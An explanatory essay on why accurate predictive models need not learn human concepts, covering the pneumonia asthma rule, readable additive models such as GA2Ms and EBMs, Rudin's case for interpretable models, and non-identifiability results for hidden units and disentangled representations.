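# Why accurate models may not learn human concepts

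## What prediction rewards and what a human concept is

Most predictive models learn from examples, such as photographs labelled with the object they show or hospital records labelled with whether the patient died. Their builders judge them by how often their answers are right, not by the intermediate quantities they compute to reach those answers. A model can therefore be very accurate even if the distinctions it draws along the way correspond only roughly, or not at all, to ones a person would recognise.

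Whether an accurate model learns human concepts matters to anyone who wants to check how it reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, has argued for this kind of checking in medicine, where he builds risk models that doctors can read and correct. Other researchers expect models that predict well to learn human concepts, since people presumably have those concepts because they are useful.

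### What training scores

The usual setting is supervised learning. Builders collect many pairs of inputs and correct outputs (labels), and a learning algorithm uses them to produce a model that can give outputs for new inputs. In one example from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the input is a CT scan image and the output is the probability that it shows a cancerous tumour.

A neural network computes its output in stages. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a network of depth three as a chain of functions, f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another. Each function is a layer. The last is the output layer, and the others are hidden layers. The numbers a network computes between its input and output are its *representation* of that input. A *hidden unit* (or neuron) is one of those numbers, at a fixed place in the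 network.

Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly one unit feeds the next, so as to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the method that most neural networks still use, and their loss was squared error:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The sum runs over every training case and every output unit, where y is the output the network gave and d is the output it should have given. The formula doesn't include hidden units, but training still changes them. The method works backwards from the output error, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how a small change in each weight would raise or lower E. A hidden unit's desired state is "not specified by the task", so it can behave in any way that improves the outputs.

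Even the best possible model has this gap. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the loss and the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), together determine the best possible predictor. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with a certain record die, and count death as 1 and survival as 0. A model that outputs p for that record has an expected squared error of 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which is smallest at p = 0.2. If the loss counts mistakes instead, the best answer is the more likely label, survival. Neither loss depends on how the model reaches its answer. A network could reach 0.2 through age and blood pressure, or through some quantity that no doctor has a word for, and its loss would be the same.

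P(Y | X) also does not determine the best answer for inputs that never occur in the data. Besides the loss, a real network's architecture and starting weights steer training towards some solutions over others, an effect called inductive bias. If human concepts appear in a network without anyone labelling them, they must come from inductive bias, the structure of the data, or both.

Models trained to predict do sometimes learn human concepts. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt"), the network had to name the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no explicit information about nationality, age or ancestry. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts, and after 1,500 passes it also got the other four right.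 The paper gives plain interpretations for three of the six hidden units in one group: one mostly separated English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. This result is encouraging, but the whole task was about kinship and the two trees matched by design, so these were the distinctions that made the facts easy to compress.

After training, the builders test the model on labelled cases that they kept back. *Accuracy* is the share of those cases that the model gets right. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, according to Google's guide for developers. If a pneumonia model has an AUC of 0.85, then 85% of the time it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient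 who survived. Both scores depend only on the outputs and the labels, so two models with identical outputs get identical scores, however different they are inside.

### What counts as a human concept

Philosophers have long argued about what concepts are. Freiesleben avoids the argument by defining concepts by what they do. They help us sort cases, so someone who has the concept of a metro can tell that both Munich and London have one. Concepts also support further tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve sums she has never seen. She may also have learned it only partly, and be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

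On this account, a concept is a *human concept* if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time. For example, nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. So people might still be able to learn a distinction that a model draws, even if they have no word for it now.

Researchers who study the insides of networks use "concept" more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, even if it has no natural human description. A *machine concept*, in this sense, is a reusable distinction that a model makes, whether or not people have a word for it. Some machine concepts are also human concepts, but researchers disagree about how many.

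It is easy to claim that some part of a model "represents" a concept, and Freiesleben proposes two tests for the claim:

1. **Coactivation.** The part is active when the model meets instances of the concept.
2. **Functional role.** Removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

If part of a network represented addition, it would be active whenever the network added, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it used to get right.

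Coactivation alone is weak evidence that a system represents a concept. If the only orange things in a set of pictures are basketballs, a researcher looking for the pattern of activity that goes with basketballs may find the pattern for orange instead. A system may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review covering neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, separates three senses of "representation". A state may carry information about something, it may carry useful information in a form that another part of the system could read, or it may affect what the system does. In the first sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Testing for the third sense usually requires an *intervention*, in which a researcher sets a state by hand and watches what changes. For example, when neuroscientists interfere with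 activity in MT, a region of the visual cortex, a monkey's judgements about the direction of moving dots change.

Baker and colleagues point out that the second test can show that a state affects behaviour without making clear what the state represents. Researchers have found the nerve activity that frogs use to detect prey, but they still disagree about what it represents. Similarly, removing a unit may ruin a model's recognition of basketballs whether the unit represents basketballs or the colour orange. Telling these possibilities apart requires cases where one is present without the other, such as a grey basketball or an actual orange.

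By this standard, the family-tree network is only half tested. Its weights show which people excite each unit, but Rumelhart and colleagues do not report switching off the "nationality" unit to see which answers went wrong.

Some philosophers want a third test. Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a representation should also be able to misrepresent, so that we can explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close versions of the first two tests but rejects this one, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and so does not belong in a list meant for diagnosis.

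### Four kinds of cue

Even a simple task leaves a model with a wide choice of things to rely on. Freiesleben imagines a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes, and sorts the available cues into four kinds:

- **Defining cues**, such as the shape that makes something a shoe.
- **Likely cues that people use**, such as laces, or the pleats of a sweater.
- **Reliable cues that people do not use**, such as fine textures typical of sweaters.
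- **Accidental cues**, such as a colour or background that happens to go with shoes in this particular set of pictures.

Training favours cues that lower the loss by predicting the label in the training data, whichever of the four kinds they belong to. An accidental cue can also work on test data. In Lipton's example of a dataset where only basketballs are orange, a classifier that calls every orange thing a basketball will also do well on held-out images, because only basketballs are orange there too.

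Models can learn both accidental and reliable cues that people don't use. More varied data can expose an accidental cue, because it will eventually include a counterexample such as an orange sofa. It won't expose a cue like sweater texture, which does predict sweaters. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model err, are one reason to think models use cues of this second kind. If they do, better data will make them more accurate without making their concepts more human.

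### Where names and concepts come apart

People usually learn about a model's concepts from the names on input columns, hidden units or charts. These names can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

*People can misread the learned effect of a named input.* A simple model of flu risk might include "vaccinated" among its inputs. Lipton notes that the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no other input for frailty, the vaccination input will partly act as a proxy for it, and the vaccine can look harmful. People understand what "vaccinated" means but mistake its weight for the effect of the vaccine. Caruana's best-known example, a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others, is of this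 type.

In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a text network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) accepts that the label isn't bad at first glance, but argues that the unit represents a machine concept that overlaps with sentiment and probably differs from the human notion in systematic ways nobody has worked out. The paper favours giving this concept a new name as a reminder of the difference. Labelling concepts during training does not remove the problem, because a model's concept scores can still pick up information beyond the labelled concepts, which researchers call leakage.

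The usual example of a unit with no human name is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program recognised some general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand. They infer this from AlphaGo's play and do not identify a unit inside the program that passes the two tests.

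People can also understand the same name differently. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient, and that an expert may attach a different meaning to a familiar label than the people who annotated the data did. They conclude that whether a concept is interpretable depends on the person. A description can also work for a model without making sense to people. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught a language model new words for behaviours such as answering in a single sentence, then asked it what the words meant. Some of its descriptions looked odd or irrelevant to people, but reliably produced the behaviour when the researchers used them in a prompt in place of the new word.

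Some philosophers believe in natural kinds, categories such as the chemical elements that exist whatever anybody's goals are. If most human concepts are like that, accurate prediction may push a model towards them, and builders can hope it will learn them without their having to supply them. But Freiesleben allows that many human concepts may be conventions. People would then have to supply them, either by building the model from terms they already understand or by labelling the concepts they want it to use. People could instead learn the model's own concepts, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend where existing words are inadequate. The choice between these approaches depends on what, if anything, makes a predictive concept a human one.

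## The pneumonia study and the case for readable models

In the mid-1990s, researchers studying cost-effective health care tried to use machine learning to decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. They planned to predict each patient's probability of death, admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. A simpler model trained on the same problem had learned a rule that could have endangered some patients, and nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

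Caruana worked on the project and has since used it to argue that high accuracy on test data is not enough reason to trust a model.

### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Medical experts chose 46 inputs from more than 250 in the records, including age, asthma, temperature and blood tests. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had only eight hidden units.

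The networks' advantage depended on the dataset and the measure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each input one weight and adds up the results. On the 14,199 patients, the gap in AUC was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues instead measured the share of patients who died among those a model predicted would survive, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

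One of the other methods learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the researchers asked the doctors on the project about it. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble early and see a doctor sooner, and that hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. The explanation is plausible, but it is the doctors' judgement, and neither of Caruana's accounts reports a measurement of how much the extra care mattered.

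The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern, since a less accurate method had. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they worried mainly about similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. So the researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

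### Why the test set rewards the rule

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had presumably received the same fast, intensive care. A model that gives asthmatics a low risk will therefore rank them more accurately, and get a higher AUC, than a model that agrees with the doctors about asthma.

The trouble is that each label records what happened to a patient under the care they actually received, while the decision depends on what would happen without it:

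- The data can be used to estimate P(death | patient's record, usual hospital care).
- The decision requires P(death | patient's record, treatment at home).

Cooper and colleagues were aware of this gap. Everyone in their database had been in hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have one at home. That assumption probably fails for patients with asthma. They note that the ideal dataset would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would be unethical. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same pattern.

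Caruana points out that an insurance company forecasting deaths under usual care should use the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A model with this pattern is still wrong for deciding whom to admit.

### How a GA2M works

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces logistic regression's single weight per input with a curve, so that risk can, for example, stay flat until age 50 and then climb. A *GA2M* also includes a few heat maps, each showing the joint effect of two inputs:

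g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is the heat map for one pair of inputs. The link function g turns a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log odds can be any number, so the model can calculate them by adding separate scores.

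The fitting goes roughly like this:

1. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using one input only, and adds a small part of the result to that input's curve. It then moves to the next input and keeps cycling through them all. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that this can take as many as ten thousand iterations. Because each step is small, the order of the inputs makes little difference.
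2. Once the curves are done, the algorithm ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and adds heat maps for the best ones. Cross-validation, which means testing on parts of the training data held out in turn, sets the number of pairs. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.
3. The researchers repeat the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and average the results. The spread between the resamples also gives rough error bars for each curve.
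4. They shift each curve and heat map so that its average score over the training patients is zero, and adjust the baseline to match the overall death rate.

A patient with a 10% risk of death has log odds of ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.197. If one more term adds a score of −0.3, the total becomes −2.497, which converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.497) ≈ 0.076, so the risk falls from 10% to about 7.6%. A score of +1 would instead raise the 10% risk to about 23%. The same score changes the probability by different amounts at different starting points. For a patient at 50%, a score of −0.3 lowers the risk to about 43%.

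### What the curves showed

Caruana and colleagues compared five models on the pneumonia data, and the GA2M had the highest AUC. It almost tied for first on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost, the two less readable methods in the comparison, both combine many small models.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
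|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM (no pairs) | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The differences in accuracy on pneumonia are small. Part of the gap between the GA2M and logistic regression exists because logistic regression used ranges drawn up by medical experts, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When the researchers gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The ranges made sense to doctors but lost some information that was useful for prediction.

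The GA2M had also learned that asthma lowers risk. This time the researchers could see it on a chart, along with several other oddities:

- **Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain** also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s, because the rule learner had not produced rules about them.
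- **Heart rate** had a strange curve, with high risk at 10–30 and 125–200 beats per minute and little change between 40 and 120. It turned out that the data contained no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. The database stores both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. So the curve has nothing behind it in the range where most people's heart rates lie.
- **Age** made little difference until about 50, then raised risk steadily, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second is harder to explain and may be an artefact.

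A doctor can fix a term by setting it to zero or by redrawing its curve. If a doctor changed the asthma score from −0.3 to +0.3, an asthmatic whose predicted risk would be 10% without the asthma term would go from 7.6% to about 13%. Setting a term to zero doesn't shift the model's average score, because every term averages zero over the training patients. The new value has to come from medical knowledge, since the data contain no asthmatics treated at home. The repaired model would probably do slightly worse on the original test set, so a doctor can't use its AUC there to confirm that the repair was right.

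According to Caruana, deleting the asthma column before training would not solve the problem, because other inputs correlated with asthma could absorb some of its effect and make it harder to spot. He recommends keeping inputs like asthma in the data and editing the model after training. Even then, some of the effect may remain in related terms, such as the one for wheezing.

The readmission study tested whether the method would still work with far more inputs. It had 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs, and the GA2M ended up with more than 4,400 terms. That is too many charts for anyone to read, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much each one added to a particular patient's risk. One patient, with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, had been an inpatient 19 times in the past 12 months. For another high-risk patient, the top terms were mostly drugs used in chemotherapy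 or to treat its side effects. Sorting the terms this way makes single predictions easy to follow, but a bad term could go unnoticed for a long time if it never ranks near the top for the patients whom doctors happen to check.

Later work has tried to make models like this easier to check and repair. *GAM Changer* (2021) is an interactive tool for editing additive models. Researchers at the Lengerich Lab use language models to describe the curves, point out surprising ones and suggest repairs, which could help when a model has thousands of terms. Microsoft calls its version of the method the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). InterpretML's *Package {interpret}* (2026), the software for the R language, still refers users to the 2015 paper. People also use EBMs outside medicine. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses them to help control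 wind farms, but warns that an expert may not be able to justify what the curves show.

### From named inputs to hidden units

The pneumonia case doesn't show that neural networks learn concepts foreign to people, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do. Every input already had a human name, and what could mislead people was a learned relation, as with the vaccination input in Lipton's flu example. Logistic regression, which has no hidden units, learned the same relation.

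A relation between two named things can mislead people, and one that involves a hidden unit should be harder to catch, because the quantity the unit represents may have no name. To test a neural network for the asthma problem, a researcher can switch asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk falls, but they have to think of asthma first. If the network had instead grouped patients by some combination of blood tests and age that no doctor has a word for, nobody would know to test for it, and a doctor who was shown the group might have no opinion about whether its risk looked wrong.

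This argument seems right, and the chest pain pattern gives it some support, since the pattern went unnoticed for about two decades even though "chest pain" is an ordinary input. But the argument doesn't show how often networks rely on quantities that people have no words for.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further than Caruana. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people should build readable models from the start. She criticises the common practice of training a black box and then using a second, simpler model to explain it.

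Rudin's main objection is that a second model built to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched what the black box computes, it could replace the black box. If it is wrong for 10% of cases, users don't know which 10%. It can also match the black box's predictions while using different information. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so in her view COMPAS could have produced the same scores without using race directly.

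Rudin also gives practical reasons. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin suggests that governments consider banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Other researchers think that carefully validating a model's performance is enough, whether or not anyone can read the model.

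Rudin argues that good readable models are worth looking for because real data usually allow many different models to come close to the best accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. She accepts that finding them can take a lot of computation and expert time.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must *necessarily* be traded for readability. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as medical records. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues assume that people often do have to trade one for the other, and offer the GA2M as a way to give up less. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the lower accuracy of additive models as generally acknowledged.

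How well readable models have done since then depends a lot on which models they are compared with. They do well against boosted trees, which were for years the usual choice for tables of data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC on 24 real datasets of 0.9080 for EBMs, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost, both boosted-tree systems. These differences are too small to matter for most purposes.

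EBMs do worse on *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date as new methods appear. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on how often each one beats the others. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that 1,000 points corresponds to a random forest with default settings. *TabAbax* (2026) reports these results on the benchmark's 51 datasets:

| Method | Elo | Share of comparisons won |
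|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-ranked method | 1,957 | 95% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 62% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 45% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 19% |

Elo counts wins without regard to their size, so a method that loses narrowly on most datasets still gets a low rating. This may explain much of the difference between the two comparisons with LightGBM. The lead of methods like Kumo-Tabular, one of a new group of foundation models for tables, is harder to explain away. These models hold the top places on the leaderboard, and a person can't read them term by term. Judged only by accuracy on a fixed dataset, readable models now seem to be behind, even on tables.

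Rudin would object to the fixed dataset. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them helped much more. The heart-rate gap is the kind of mistake she has in mind, and a benchmark with a fixed dataset doesn't measure the benefit of finding it. It is unclear how much this would help in other projects, since it depends on having experts with the time to look.

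*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs were among the two best methods for predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no questions like the pneumonia one, no method reliably outperformed the others. Someone who wants a readable model may therefore have to try several, and these can describe the same data differently.

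### When equally accurate curves disagree

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on ten datasets, including the Broward County data. They found that models with nearly the same accuracy could produce very different curves.

Three of the Broward County models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. One showed no effect of race on the risk of rearrest, while the other two showed a clear one. One showed no effect of time spent in jail, and another showed risk rising steeply with it. A person who saw only one of these models would have no reason to doubt it.

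Some of the disagreement comes from the order in which the algorithms use inputs. A standard EBM takes each input in turn, so even a weak one can help reduce the error. Chang and colleagues also built a version that always picks the input that reduces the error most. This version used stronger inputs that are correlated with race, and its race curve was almost flat. Its predictions can still reflect racial patterns in the data, but its race chart doesn't show them. The researchers therefore prefer models that spread the effect over many inputs, although they say there is no easy way to judge which version is closer to the real causes.

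They also found what look like small versions of the asthma pattern. In data from intensive-care patients, the predicted risk rises with blood pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors use these values as thresholds for treatment, so patients just above one of them probably get more aggressive care. Smoother additive models missed the dips. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. So a doctor can't tell from the chart alone whether a dip comes from medical practice or from the fitting method.

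The pneumonia curves have a similar problem. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues also fitted an additive model with smooth curves called splines. It was less accurate than the GA2M and lacked much of its detail, which they took as a sign that the extra detail was probably real. Chang and colleagues later got a spline model to an AUC of 0.852 on the pneumonia data, against 0.853 for an EBM without pairwise interactions. These scores are so close that accuracy gives little reason to prefer the jagged age curve to the smooth one.

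Better error bars would help identify details in the curves that arise by chance, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) applies formal statistical methods to the curves. Error bars would not have helped with asthma, because that pattern was really in the data. With enough patients, the error bar would be very narrow and the score would still be negative.

Caruana and colleagues say clearly that their curves show correlations, not causes. Adding or removing inputs and retraining the model would change some of the remaining curves. A readable model shows exactly how it turns inputs into a prediction, but people need outside knowledge to explain the patterns in the data. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might well accept a misleading curve for something they know less about.

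### Inputs that nobody can read

All of these models start from inputs that mean something to people. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and a bird could appear anywhere in it, so a curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects the chance that the picture contains a bird would be useless. Language models take in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People can read most of those, but the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it, so a separate curve for each token wouldn't explain much either.

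Rudin accepts that her usual tools don't apply to pixels, and says that people have to define readability separately for each field. For images, she describes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-colored sparrows it was trained on. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. The user can see which patches the network matched, and the network uses those matches to classify the picture. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so the user has to guess whether two heads matched because of their shape, their colour or some texture that a birdwatcher would never use.

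## Why correct predictions leave the concepts undetermined

The bird network that Rudin describes learns its own measure of similarity, because it is trained only to name the right bird. Similarly, when any network learns from labels, the labels don't specify what its hidden units should represent. For every network that predicts well, infinitely many others make exactly the same predictions with different hidden units, and the labels provide no basis for choosing among them.

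### Same predictions, different units

Cut a network in two at a hidden layer. The first part, g, turns the input x into hidden units, and the second part, f, turns those units into a prediction, so the output is f(g(x)). Now change the hidden units as follows:

1. Choose any invertible function T. This means that T has an inverse, T⁻¹, which turns T's output back into its input.
2. Add T to the end of the first part, so that the hidden units become T(g(x)).
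3. Add T⁻¹ to the start of the second part, so that f receives the same numbers as before.

The new network computes

f(T⁻¹(T(g(x)))) = f(g(x))

The two networks agree on every possible input, including inputs that nobody has collected, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

For example, suppose that a set of pictures shows balls that differ only in size and brightness. Let s and b be a ball's size and brightness, measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. One network has a hidden unit for s and another for b. A second network has these units instead:

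u = (s + b)/√2

v = (s − b)/√2

The unit u is high for large, bright balls, and v is high for large, dark ones. If the task is to predict 3s + b, the second network can compute it as about 2.83u + 1.41v. For a ball with s = 1 and b = 0, u and v are both about 0.71, and both networks predict 3.

A researcher who looks for a "size" unit in the second network won't find one. Both units have a correlation of 0.71 with size, and their correlations with brightness are 0.71 and −0.71. An average ball, a large dark ball and a small bright ball can all have u = 0. The network still contains the information about size, since s = (u + v)/√2, but the researcher has to think of size before looking for that combination. The units cos θ · s + sin θ · b and sin θ · s − cos θ · b work just as well for any angle θ, and T doesn't have to be linear.

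Some changes of this kind are harmless, but mixing size with brightness is not. If T only swaps the two units or doubles one of them, a person can still read size from one unit and brightness from the other. Statisticians call the units *identifiable* if the data and the training task allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes like these.

This matters because people want to use the units. Someone who takes u for size and raises it by 1 will also raise brightness by the same 0.71 standard deviations. Further training can also reveal hidden differences. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that two sets of weights can define the same language model, and so get the same test loss, but respond differently when developers fine-tune them on new data.

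In practice, the network's architecture constrains T. If the second part starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden units, changing its weights is enough to undo a linear T, but undoing a more complicated T may require extra layers. Many networks also apply a fixed function to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. This treats individual units differently from mixtures of them, which is one reason single neurons may be special.

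### Learning from pictures without labels

In the example, looking for hidden units that vary independently can't distinguish size and brightness from u and v, because both pairs are independent and normally distributed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

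Their paper is about *disentangled* representations, which encode each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour, in a separate part. Researchers had hoped that networks could learn these from unlabelled pictures. They usually assume that each picture arises in two steps: some process samples the factors z₁, z₂, … independently, then produces a picture x from them. The network is given only x, not the factors.

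The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions m with both of these properties:

- **Same distribution.** The new factors m(z) have exactly the same joint distribution as the old factors z.
- **Complete mixing.** ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere. In other words, a small change in any one old factor changes every new factor.

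The proof builds m out of simple steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the resulting list by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. This turns independent standard normals into independent standard normals, but each new number is a mixture of all the old ones.
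4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that the numbers have their original distributions again.

The u and v in the last example come from step 3 alone. If size and brightness were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a ball with size 0.84 and brightness 0.50 would get the new values 0.76 and 0.76. Raising only its brightness to 0.84 would change both new values, to 0.92 and 0.50. But across all the balls, the new values would still be independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

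A world that makes pictures from z and a world that makes them from m(z) produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the pictures can't determine which world produced them, and a representation that separates the factors of one world must mix the factors of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is true even with infinite data, whereas with infinite labelled data even a simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar examples can learn to predict as well as possible.

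Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999 for the problem of separating mixed signals. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones. It also allows for any possible world, and the real one may have structure that helps determine the concepts.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how much this matters in practice. All were variational autoencoders, which are trained to compress a picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and then redraw it from them. The pictures were generated from known factors, such as the shape, size and position of a simple figure, so the researchers could score how well each model separated the factors. They compared six methods, which add different penalties meant to give each factor its own number. They ran each method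 at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, using 50 random seeds for each combination. The seeds set the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

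A developer without labels would also have trouble recognising the lucky runs. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reproduces its input images, didn't reliably identify the models that had separated the factors. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one set of images and using them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model 59.3% of the time when they used the same score for both sets, and 54.9% of the time when they also changed the score.

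The study used simple images and methods from 2019, and other penalty strengths might have worked better. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight sets of images and reaches the same conclusions. It also finds that which models count as disentangled can depend on the score used.

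### What labels add

The theorem is about learning without labels, so it doesn't apply directly to a pneumonia model or a bird classifier, whose training labels add information. If the label is a ball's size, an accurate network's output has to be close to that size rather than a mixture of size and brightness.

The change-of-coordinates argument still applies, because training compares the labels only with the network's output. A network that predicts 3s + b perfectly may compute it from s and b, from u and v, or from any other invertible mixture of s and b. This version is simpler than the theorem, because ordinary supervised training doesn't require the new units to be independent or to have any particular distribution.

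Supervised training can even require less of a network than training an autoencoder does. An autoencoder has to keep enough information to redraw the picture, while a classifier only has to keep what its label depends on. If the label depended only on s + b, the single unit u would be enough, and the network could discard v, in which case no formula could recover the size from its hidden units.

Labels for many different tasks narrow the choice further, and some theorems give conditions under which they are enough to recover the underlying factors.

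### Right sums, wrong digits

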